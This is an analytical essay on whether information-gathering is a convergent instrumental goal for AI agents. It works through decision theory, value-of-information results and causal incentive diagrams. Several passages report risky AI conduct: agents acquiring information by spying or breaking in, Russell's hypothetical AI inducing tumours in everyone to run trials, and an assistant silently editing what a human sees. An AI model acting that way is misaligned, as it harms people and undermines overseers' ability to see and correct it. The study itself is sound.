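# Information Gathering, Sensors and Experimental Access as Convergent Instrumental Goals

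## Instrumental goals and the difference between lacking facts and lacking computing power

A convergent instrumental goal is one that would help an agent achieve almost any end it might have. Researchers who study advanced AI usually give survival and acquiring resources as examples. They use the idea to predict how a capable system might behave when nobody knows exactly what it is trying to achieve. Information is also a plausible candidate, since most plans go better with the relevant facts, but the founding texts on the subject contain only a few lines about it and much more about matter, energy and computing power.

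The vocabulary comes from decision theory. An agent is a system that acts to bring something about. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described it as a system that takes whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers internally. An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals only as a means to them.

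To compare actions whose results are uncertain, decision theorists give each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability if the agent takes that action. Suppose a traveller rates arriving on time at 1 and arriving late at 0.4. A train that is punctual nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and a bus that is punctual half the time has 0.7, so she takes the train. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents always choose the action with the highest expected utility. He admits that the assumption is substantive, but it concerns how agents pursue their goals and leaves open what the goals are.

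The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives filing a tax return as an everyday example of a convergent instrumental goal. Hardly anyone wants to fill in the forms, but people who fail to file get into trouble, which would interfere with running a bakery as much as with learning the cello. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's ambitions can therefore still predict, with fair confidence, that the stranger will file.

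### What the founding texts say about information

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. They would try to understand and improve themselves, to protect themselves and their utility functions, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In his talk on the same argument, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and did not include information.

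Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such things: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He gives information one sentence, under cognitive enhancement, writing that "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information" because, like greater intelligence, it improves decisions. A footnote adds the standard measure, the value of information, which is the expected utility of the best decision made with an observation minus that of the best decision made without it. He also allows for exceptions, such as an agent with a reliable adviser. He discusses computing power separately,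 under resources, where he says more of it would let a superintelligence run faster and for longer, but he doesn't compare it with information.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, instead treats information as one of the resources an agent could take from others. His example is a chess robot that values only winning games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. He adds that agents in general would be motivated to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". This remark comes in a paragraph about taking resources from others.

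The chess robot also shows that this grouping hides the difference between lacking facts and lacking computing power. A book of openings records other people's analysis, which a fast enough computer could in principle reproduce from the rules. A scouting report can contain facts that no search through chess positions would reveal, such as that next week's opponent plays badly when short of time. Omohundro proposed a general rule for dividing resources among an agent's parts, including its sense organs, but he did not use it to ask whether the robot should buy a sensor or a processor.

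*Convergent instrumental strategies*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, comes closer. It has separate entries for gaining evidence, increasing sensory bandwidth and performing experiments, and lists them alongside fast computing hardware. The entry on evidence is sensibly limited to evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses which call for different strategies. But the page doesn't rank the items or explain when one would matter more than another.

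The first attempt to formalize the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically left out information. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe of separate regions, each of which changes state according to a fixed rule that depends on what the agent does there. Resources widen the set of actions open to the agent. They argued that under fairly general conditions such an agent will take resources even from regions whose state it does not care about. The agent picks the best of all feasible plans. It also knows in advance how every region will respond, so a sensor would be worthless to it. This is a reasonable simplification in a model of resources, but it means the model can't be used to judge how much an agent would value information.

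Tarsney reintroduced uncertainty and concluded that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal. He includes both gathering new evidence and improving one's own thinking to extract more from existing evidence. He treats compute separately, as an all-purpose resource like money and energy. His conclusion therefore applies to both new sensors and better algorithms, and gives no reason to prefer either.

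Critics have disputed the inference that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to hoard resources. The case for gathering information is a little stronger in this example, since the quickest delivery may well depend on finding out which shop is open. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. For example, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, although the money would be useful.

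Defenders of the thesis accept part of this. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a traveller who could get to San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket but would be foolish to buy it if someone else sells one for $400. Similarly, a camera or a laboratory is worth buying only if it serves the agent's goals better than other uses of the money, such as renting more processors.

### A number to factor and a coin to guess

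Whether a sensor beats a processor depends on what the agent is short of, and two small puzzles show the difference.

Factoring is a computation-limited problem, because the evidence already fixes the answer and the missing input is processing. For example, one can find the two prime factors of 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first prime that divides it exactly is 83, which gives 83 × 97. Larger numbers take longer. For a product of two fifty-digit primes, trying divisors one at a time could take something like 10<sup>50</sup> divisions, and although much better methods exist, the work still grows steeply with the length of the number. A faster machine or a cleverer method would help, but new observations from a telescope or laboratory would not.

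Now suppose an agent has to estimate how often a bent coin in a closed box would land heads. If it starts out treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it will guess one half, and it will still guess one half after a century of thought. If it opens the box, tosses the coin *n* times and counts *h* heads, its best estimate becomes (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Seventy heads in a hundred tosses give 71/102, or about 0.70. The typical error is at most about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.025 after 400, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. The arithmetic is trivial. This is an information-limited problem, meaning that the missing input is facts about the world, and more thinking about the same evidence helps little or not at all.

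Song (2026) proved a general version of the point in *Foundations of Generative Solvability*. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same data, and no single way of answering a task succeeds in both, then every procedure has a failure rate of at least one half in one of them. With *k* such worlds the bound is 1/*k*. It holds for any amount of memory, computation or data of the same kind. If the box holds a coin that lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, a million photographs of the closed lid don't help the agent work out which. It needs facts that would differ between the two cases.

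Song's bound, however, applies only when the worlds require different answers. An agent that only has to say whether a thousand tosses will include at least one head can answer yes without opening the box, since yes is almost certain to be right for either coin. A problem is therefore information-limited only if the missing fact affects what the agent should do.

Most real problems combine a lack of facts with a lack of computing power. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers decision makers who already have the evidence but still cannot easily use it. For example, a regulator may have the result of a drug-safety test and understand how the trial design, the patients' outcomes and the laboratory procedures combined to produce it, but not know how probable that result would be if the drug were safe and how probable if it were not. Working this out from a description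 of the process can be extremely hard. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, then unless one action is best whatever the truth, no algorithm can find the best action in every such case within a practical time, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. This holds even when the test has only two possible results. These are worst cases, and random sampling gets close to the best decision, with high probability, when the number of possible results is modest. But the regulator may well need a trial to get the facts and then a good deal of computing to interpret them.

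Classical information theory cannot describe the second half of her trouble, the lack of computing power, because its standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing capacity, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out. For such an observer, the number 8,051 already contains its factors, 83 and 97. Epiplexity, the paper's proposed alternative, measures what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and by this measure processing can create information. The contrast between the two puzzles therefore exists only for agents with finite compute, since an agent with unlimited compute would have only information-limited problems left.

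Stories about dangerous AI have drawn on both kinds of problem, mostly without remarking on it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention two examples. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. In the other story, an AI told to cure cancer kidnaps human test subjects or multiplies robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Minsky's machine has a problem like factoring, which requires processing but no new measurements. The cancer AI needs laboratories because existing records don't show which treatment will work in a living body.

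### Four things an agent might seek

"Seeking information" can mean acquiring any of several things. An observation channel is any route by which facts reach an agent, such as a camera, a database connection or a person who answers questions. Stored data are the records themselves. An actuator is anything through which the agent changes the world, such as a robot arm, an online account or a person who follows requests. Experimental access is the ability to intervene and see the results, where intervening means setting a variable by action instead of watching the value it happens to take.

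| What the agent obtains | What it supplies | In the case of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Facts that somebody has already recorded | A log of earlier tosses |
| An observation channel | New facts about whatever happens within its range | A camera over a table where other people toss the coin |
| An actuator | The power to change something, but no facts by itself | A mechanical hand, with no view of how the coin lands |
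| Experimental access | Facts about what follows when the agent sets the conditions | The hand and the camera together |

The log is usually the easiest to get, but it contains only what its keepers thought to record. If the same person always tosses the coin, heads up and from a low height, the camera records the combined effect of the coin and her habits, and more film of her tosses will not separate them. An agent that controls the toss can vary the height and the starting face to find out which matters.

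The mechanical hand is the hardest to interpret from outside, because an agent might want an actuator to learn, but might equally want one to pursue its final goal directly. Acquiring a robot arm does not by itself show that an AI system wants information.

In an example from 2019, which Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the whole biomedical literature and generated millions of promising but untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living human being to run the trials. The system uses stored data and computing power to find the compounds, but once it has exhausted what those can provide, it needs experiments to test them.

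Thorstad doubts that a capable system would behave like this. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up such research, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means. His objection also concerns only what the system would be willing to do, and doesn't challenge the story's premise that trials were the missing input. A scrupulous system would still need trials, and would have to ask for volunteers.

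An agent that lacks facts or computing power could therefore put its effort into getting records, sensors, actuators or experiments, or into getting more compute to process the information it already has. Which of these would it want, how strongly, and over what alternatives?

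## Why information is useful for almost any goal

An agent can work out what an observation is worth before making it. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined the quantity in 1966. The agent lists the results it might see, finds its best action after each one, and averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighting each by the probability of the result. It then subtracts the expected utility of the best action it could take straight away:

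value of information = Σ<sub>e</sub> P(*e*) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(*s* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *s*) − max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, *a* over the available actions and *e* over the possible results, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of taking action *a* in state *s*. The posterior P(*s* | *e*) is the agent's probability for *s* after taking *e* into account.

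Suppose the world is in state A with probability 0.6 and in state B with probability 0.4. An agent guesses the state and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without a test, it should guess A, which gives an expected reward of 0.6. A perfect test would raise that to 1, so the test is worth 0.4.

Now suppose the test is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever state the world is in. Each cell below gives the probability that the test has a certain result and a certain guess is correct.

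| | Test result A | Test result B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Guess B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

An agent that ignores the test and always guesses A gets 0.60, the total of the top row. An agent that picks the better guess in each column gets 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, so the test is worth 0.20.

With a test that is only 55 per cent accurate, the top row becomes 0.33 and 0.27 and the bottom row 0.18 and 0.22. Guessing A is now better in both columns, so the agent guesses A whatever the result and still expects 0.60. The test does carry some information, since result A raises the probability of state A to about 0.65 and result B lowers it to about 0.55. But neither shift changes the guess, so the test has no value to the agent. In this game a test helps only if its accuracy is above 60 per cent, which is how often the agent would be right without it.

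### Good's theorem

The weak test's information had zero value, and free information can never have negative value for an ideal agent. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967 to answer a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

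Before Good, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note he left unpublished when he died in 1930. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner. Hosiasson compared a bettor's expected gains over a series of bets with more and with less information.

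The proof has four steps.

1. Let *f*(*a*, *e*) be the sum, over all states, of P(*s*) × P(*e* | *s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). This is the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the result would be *e*. The cells of the table above are examples.
2. An agent that acts at once has to choose one action for all these cases. Since one of the results would have occurred, the expected utility of an action is the sum of its *f*(*a*, *e*) over all results. The agent picks the action with the largest sum. Call it *a*\*.
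3. An agent that looks first sees result *e* with probability P(*e*) and then picks the best action given its posterior. By the rules of probability, P(*e*) × P(*s* | *e*) = P(*s*) × P(*e* | *s*), so each result contributes the largest value of *f*(*a*, *e*) available for that result. The expected utility of looking first is the sum of these largest values.
4. For each result, the largest value is at least *f*(*a*\*, *e*), because *a*\* is still one of the options. Adding up over the results, looking first is worth at least as much as acting at once.

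The gain is strictly positive unless one action is best after every possible result, as guessing A was with the weak test. Ahmed and Salow compare the last step to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. If a government gives each US state the tax regime that produces the most income there, total national income will be at least as high as under any single regime.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

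- The observation is free. It costs no money, time or opportunity, and every action that was available before it remains available afterwards.
- Making the observation does not affect the events on which the success of the agent's actions depends. It may change only the agent's beliefs about them.
- The agent maximizes expected utility, both when it decides whether to look and when it acts.
- The agent conditionalizes, meaning that after result *e* its probability for each state is the one it previously assigned to that state given *e*. It also knows beforehand that it will do so.
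- The possible results do not overlap, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.

Good's proof also assumes that the agent can find the best action after every possible result without using any time or processing power, which no real agent can do. The proof is valid, so an agent that does better by not looking must violate one of the assumptions. Philosophers have found many such cases, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false.

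Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem is only about expected value. In the example, there is a 0.32 probability that the 80 per cent test corrects a wrong guess and a 0.12 probability that it turns a right guess into a wrong one. The test is therefore worth 0.20 on average, but in 12 per cent of cases the agent would have done better without it.

The inequality holds for any utilities, whether the agent wants to cure a disease or count blades of grass. This is the main reason to think that information is useful for almost any goal, though "useful" here means only that having it is never worse than not having it.

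Good also extended the argument to evidence the agent already holds. Ayer had asked why people should use all the evidence they have, and the theorem might seem to cover only collecting more. According to Torsell, Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and worth making if the cost is negligible. The theorem therefore applies to searching old files as well as taking new measurements, and it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

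### When one source is better for everyone

Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. An agent choosing between two sensors needs to compare them with each other, and which one is better usually depends on the agent's goal. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one sensor is at least as good as the other for every goal.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, described an experiment by the probability of each result in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the decision, an agent can achieve with the first anything it can achieve with the second. This can't be checked decision by decision, because there are infinitely many possible decisions. Blackwell related it to a condition that is much easier to check, namely that adding noise to the results of the first experiment can reproduce the second. Economists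 call the noisy copy a garbling.

For example, an agent with the 80 per cent test could reverse each result with probability 5/12. The test would then be right with probability 0.8 × 7/12 + 0.2 × 5/12 = 0.55, the same as the weak test. So the 80 per cent test is at least as good as the weak one in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs.

In QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, the better test has three results, which occur with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The middle result is equally likely in both states, so it is not evidence for either. Replacing each middle result with one of the other two, chosen by a coin toss, gives a two-result test that is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent then no longer knows when it has good evidence. With the original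 test, a first or third result makes one state about 86 per cent likely, while the two-result test never makes the agent more than 75 per cent sure. This difference could matter a great deal to an agent that should act only when it is more than 80 per cent sure.

Blackwell's theorem is that one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with noise added. If the second is a garbling, an agent with the first can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with the second. The proof of the converse uses the set of all experiments that can be made by adding noise to the first. This set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two experiments in the set is also in it. If the second experiment lies outside the set, a plane separates it from the set, and the plane's coefficients define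 the payoffs of a decision problem in which the second experiment does better. Blackwell proved the converse for two states in 1951 and for the general case in 1953.

The order leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. Suppose a car won't start because the battery is flat, the tank is empty or the starter motor has failed. A voltmeter shows whether the battery is flat, and a fuel gauge shows whether the tank is empty. Adding noise to either instrument's readings cannot turn them into the other's. A driver with a spare can of petrol and no charger would want the gauge, while one with only a charger would want the voltmeter. Without knowing what an agent can do and what it wants, we can predict its preference only when one sensor is a degraded version of another.

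### Why a little information may be worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information often has increasing returns at first, so the first few facts are worth less than the next few.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely, and the agent has to state a probability for A instead of guessing between them. It loses the square of its error, so if it states 0.5 it loses 0.25 in either case. A test with accuracy 0.5 + *t* lets it state 0.5 + *t* or 0.5 − *t*, depending on the result. This reduces its expected loss to 0.25 − *t*², so the test is worth *t*². A 51 per cent test is worth 0.0001 and a 60 per cent test 0.01, so ten times the edge over chance brings a hundred times the value. A weak test is worth so little because it changes the agent's best answer only slightly, and expected loss is nearly flat around the best answer.

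*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for the theorem. There are finitely many states and results, and a parameter sets how informative the experiment is, from zero (uninformative) upward. As the parameter rises from zero, the probabilities of the results change smoothly. As it falls back to zero, the agent's best choice after each result approaches the one choice it would have made with no information. Under these conditions the marginal value of information at zero is zero, so if information has any value at all, it must have increasing returns over some range.

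They add that this means an agent won't buy small quantities of information, and that its demand jumps from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls. A rational agent may therefore ignore a cheap, poor sensor and pay a lot for a good one.

The conditions often fail, though. If A and B are equally likely in the original guessing game, the agent is indifferent between its two guesses, so any evidence is enough to decide its guess. A 55 per cent test is then worth 0.05. The conditions also fail when information comes as a small chance of decisive evidence. If the probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, a camera that works one time in ten but then reveals the state is worth a tenth of a perfect test, or 0.04. The camera's value rises in proportion to its reliability, so one that works one time in a hundred is still worth 0.004.

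Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure is the expected reduction in entropy, which quantifies uncertainty in bits. In the guessing game, the 55 per cent test and a camera that works about seven times in a thousand each supply about 0.007 bits, but the test is worth nothing and the camera is worth about 0.003. Whitmeyer proves that if the agent gets the most useful experiment that supplies a given amount of information, marginal returns never increase and even the first fraction of a bit has positive marginal value. If the agent gets the least useful such experiment, a small amount of information is worth nothing for almost any starting beliefs.

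Whether small amounts of information are worth having depends largely on the kind of experiment available. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the experiment alone that makes the first increment of information worthless, whatever the agent's preferences. Chade and Schlee think the original assumptions are strong but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in general. They construct a case where each independent observation is worth more than the one before.

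### Agents with random goals

Good's theorem applies to one agent at a time. Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent when we know nothing about its goals, and represents that ignorance with a randomly generated utility function. Its distribution must meet three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not make a utility function any more or less likely. Every region of possible utility functions, however small, must have nonzero probability. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero.

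Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, and so determines a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. Each situation therefore offers a set of lotteries. In his simplest definition of power, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if the first offers every lottery the second does and at least one more.

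He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two situations, and a relation such as "offers more power" ranks one above the other. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower, and strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. In each case, the claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

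Information enlarges the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can choose from. For example, an agent might be deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.3. The possible outcomes are umbrella and rain, umbrella and dry, no umbrella and rain, and no umbrella and dry. Without a forecast, the agent can carry the umbrella, leave it at home, or pick at random. With a perfect forecast, it can still do any of these by ignoring the forecast, and it can also carry the umbrella exactly when it rains, or exactly when it doesn't.

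This connects Tarsney's idea of power to Blackwell's order. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez-Richet, 2017) shows that one source of information gives a decision maker a larger set of joint distributions over actions and states than another exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In the umbrella case, these distributions are the lotteries.

Tarsney proves that having a strictly larger set of lotteries to choose from is strictly but not absolutely convergent. An agent is never worse off with the larger set, because its old favourite is still available. For any new lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the old set. Nearby utility functions do the same, so together they have positive probability, and an agent is therefore more likely to choose the larger set than the smaller one.

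In the umbrella case, we can calculate how likely a random agent is to take a perfect, free forecast, ignoring utility functions with exact ties between outcomes. A random agent is as likely to prefer having the umbrella as not having it, both in rain and in dry weather. By symmetry, half of all random agents have the same preference in both kinds of weather and gain nothing from the forecast, while the other half benefit from it. If indifferent agents choose at random, as Tarsney assumes, a random agent takes the forecast with probability 3/4. This is a real tendency, but it is some way short of certainty even when the forecast is perfect and free.

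For absolute convergence, the larger set must also extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. A forecast can't allow this, because it leaves the probability of rain at 0.3. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or compute might allow it, though he admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization.

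Compute is not necessarily more attractive than information. The suggestion about resources assumes that they add new lotteries, but a faster processor would add none in the case of the bent coin in the closed box. Tarsney's argument for information needs only that the old lotteries stay available, which is true of both a free sensor and a free improvement in reasoning. If the agent has to choose between them, each will usually offer lotteries that the other doesn't.

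Costs cause the same difficulty. If the forecast costs a pound, an agent that buys it can no longer reach the outcomes in which it keeps the pound. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy his definitions exactly, and defends the definitions as idealizations, like Good's theorem. They still have some bearing on costly information, since an agent that strictly gains from a free forecast would also pay something for it, though how much depends on its utilities.

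He also tries looser definitions of power, which compare the sizes of two sets without requiring one to contain the other. Some of these also give strict convergence, but he proves that no ranking of all situations can work for every distribution of goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any outcome it likes and has an equal chance of the other three. In another, it can give any outcome it likes a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first situation, and an agent that only wants to reach one outcome will choose the second. The more common choice therefore depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Similarly, to predict whether an agent would rather have a sensor or a processor, we would need to know something about its goals and circumstances.

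### Which facts a given goal makes worth having

If we do know the goal, we can often tell, without knowing any of the numbers, which facts the agent could use. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind developed a test for this in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). A causal influence diagram is a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, and some are utilities, which the agent tries to maximize. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if its best achievable expected utility is strictly higher when it can observe the variable than when it can't. This is equivalent to the value of information being positive.

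Their example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat in order to get fit:

estimated distance ← step count ← physical activity → fitness ← calorie advice

A system decides what calorie advice to give a person, and its utility is the person's fitness. The best advice depends on how active the person is, which the system can't measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculates from the step count alone.

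A variable passes the test if it meets two conditions. First, it must not be an effect of the decision, since the agent can't observe those before deciding. Second, there must be a path from the variable to a utility that the decision can influence. The path may run along the arrows or against them, but it has to be open given the decision and everything else the agent observes. A variable the agent knows blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable. Where arrows meet this way, the path is open only if the agent knows the variable or one of its effects. For instance, a burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm. News of an earthquake is no evidence about burglars until you know that the alarm has rung, but then it makes a burglar less likely.

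In the fitness diagram, physical activity has an arrow straight to fitness, so the system has an incentive to observe it. The step count also passes the test, because a path runs back from it to physical activity and on to fitness, and the system doesn't already know anything along that path. The estimated distance fails because its path to fitness runs through the step count, which the system already has. If the tracker stopped reporting steps, that path would open and the estimate would become useful. The step count would itself become useless if the system could measure activity directly.

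An agent's goal affects what it has an incentive to learn, even if the data stay the same. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both look at which department each applicant has chosen. One wants to fill each department with the right number of good students, and has no incentive to know the applicants' gender. The other secretly wants to skew its intake towards one gender, so it may well have an incentive to infer gender from the choice of department.

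Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that no test using the diagram alone can do better than this one. Observing a variable that fails is worth nothing whatever the probabilities and payoffs, while observing one that passes would help for at least some probabilities and payoffs, which may not be the actual ones. In the guessing game, the result of the 55 per cent test passes because it depends on the state and the state affects the payoff, but with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 observing it is still worth nothing. The proof also covers only a single decision by an agent that chooses perfectly, so the diagram cannot represent the value of thinking longer.

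The results are most useful for predicting behaviour when they concern variables that the agent can't yet observe. According to Everitt and colleagues, an incentive to observe such a variable can lead the agent to infer it from the information it has, as the fitness system infers activity from steps. If the diagram leaves out some of the agent's options, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly. Their examples are a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards and a company that orders another market analysis before making a decision. The diagram shows what the player and the company would like to know, but whether the analysis is worth ordering also depends on its price.

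## When an agent should decline information

Good's theorem covers only free observations, and hardly any observation is free. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, subtracts the cost from the agent's final utility, which works even if the cost varies between states of the world. The 80 per cent test in the guessing game was worth 0.20, so an agent should buy it at 0.15 and decline it at 0.25.

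Bostrom notes that acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and that storing and processing it takes resources. He adds that an agent need not fix every flaw in its beliefs. If its probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but an agent that never bets has little reason to fix the inconsistency. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The sea squirt gives up the means of processing information rather than the information itself, but an agent with few decisions left to make has little use for either.

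An agent with many decisions ahead has more reason to gather information, because it can use the same fact repeatedly. The 80 per cent test is not worth its price of 0.25 for one guess, but it is worth 0.40 if the agent has to guess twice about the same state.

### When other people know what the agent knows

Jack Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who own corn and trade claims to next year's corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year in a good state, which has probability 0.6, or 80 in a bad one. With no forecast, each person's expected utility is 9.54. If only one person learned next year's state, they could use the old prices to sell the claims about to become worthless and buy the others, raising their expected utility to 10.21, or to 10.88 with some speculation. If everyone learned it, prices would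 adjust at once, nobody would trade, and expected utility would stay at 9.54. A public forecast becomes valuable only when people can also change what they produce.

Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, credit Hirshleifer with pointing out that public information can have negative value. The standard example is insurance. Suppose a flood will destroy the crop of one of two farmers, with equal probability. The surviving crop will be worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of her income. Without insurance, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so her expected utility is 5. If they agree beforehand to share the surviving crop, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of about 7.1. But if a perfect public forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer with the safe field will refuse, and expected utility returns to 5. Both would therefore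 pay to prevent the forecast. Either would still like to receive it secretly, because she could then sign only if her own field was going to flood. Her expected utility would be about 8.5 if the other farmer suspected nothing.

Hailin Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, describes a game in which a player loses because one other player knows that she has information. The payoffs below, from *Game theory lecture 6* (2006) with its one free parameter set to 1/3, produce the same results. They fit a story about a shopkeeper and a clerk in a shop with two safes, one full and one empty. The shopkeeper can leave the clerk in charge, or be cautious and bank most of the money first. Each cell lists the shopkeeper's payoff first.

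| | Clerk works honestly | Clerk opens the full safe | Clerk opens the empty safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper trusts the clerk | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Shopkeeper is cautious | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A clerk who doesn't know which safe is full does better by working honestly, whatever the shopkeeper does. If the shopkeeper trusts her, for example, opening a safe at random gives her 1.5 on average and honest work gives her 2. The shopkeeper can work this out, so he trusts her and both get 2. If she knows which safe is full, she does better by opening it. When the shopkeeper knows that she knows, he is cautious and both get 1, so she would be better off without the information. But if she finds out secretly, he still trusts her and she gets 3.

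Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that such examples are usually presented by comparing the equilibria of two different games. He argued for treating both situations as parts of a single larger game, and proved that a player then cannot end up worse off in equilibrium if her information improves and nobody else's changes. In the story, the clerk suffers only when the shopkeeper also learns that she knows about the safe. This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't help a clerk who can't hide what she knows.

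Knowing all the facts may also leave an agent guessing what other people will do. In an example from Awaya and Krishna, two players decide whether to invest. In a good state, investing pays whatever the other player does, and in a bad state it never pays. In a middle state, it might pay 0.8 if both invest and −0.2 if only one does. The first player knows the state. The second sees only a signal, which is reliable in the good and bad states but random in the middle one, with equal chances of being good or bad. She invests when the signal is good. In the middle state, the first player's best choice is to invest, but half the time he does so alone, so he expects 0.3. The second player invests only half the time, but the first always invests too, so she expects 0.4. In the other two states they do equally well. This comparison between the players does not show that the first would gain by knowing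 less.

### When a helper hides information

An assistant may have reason to keep information from the person it helps, even if both want the same thing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which a human and an AI assistant share a goal that only the human fully knows, and each may see things the other can't.

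An assistant that shares a human's goal often has reason to be open with her. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then do nothing or run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she should do nothing and get 0. With a log, she can run the experiment only after a successful installation, for an expected gain of 0.5. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, although this exposes its failures.

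The assistant's best policy can change when it knows something that it can't tell the human. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. If two of the five available versions are compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know that it edited the list.

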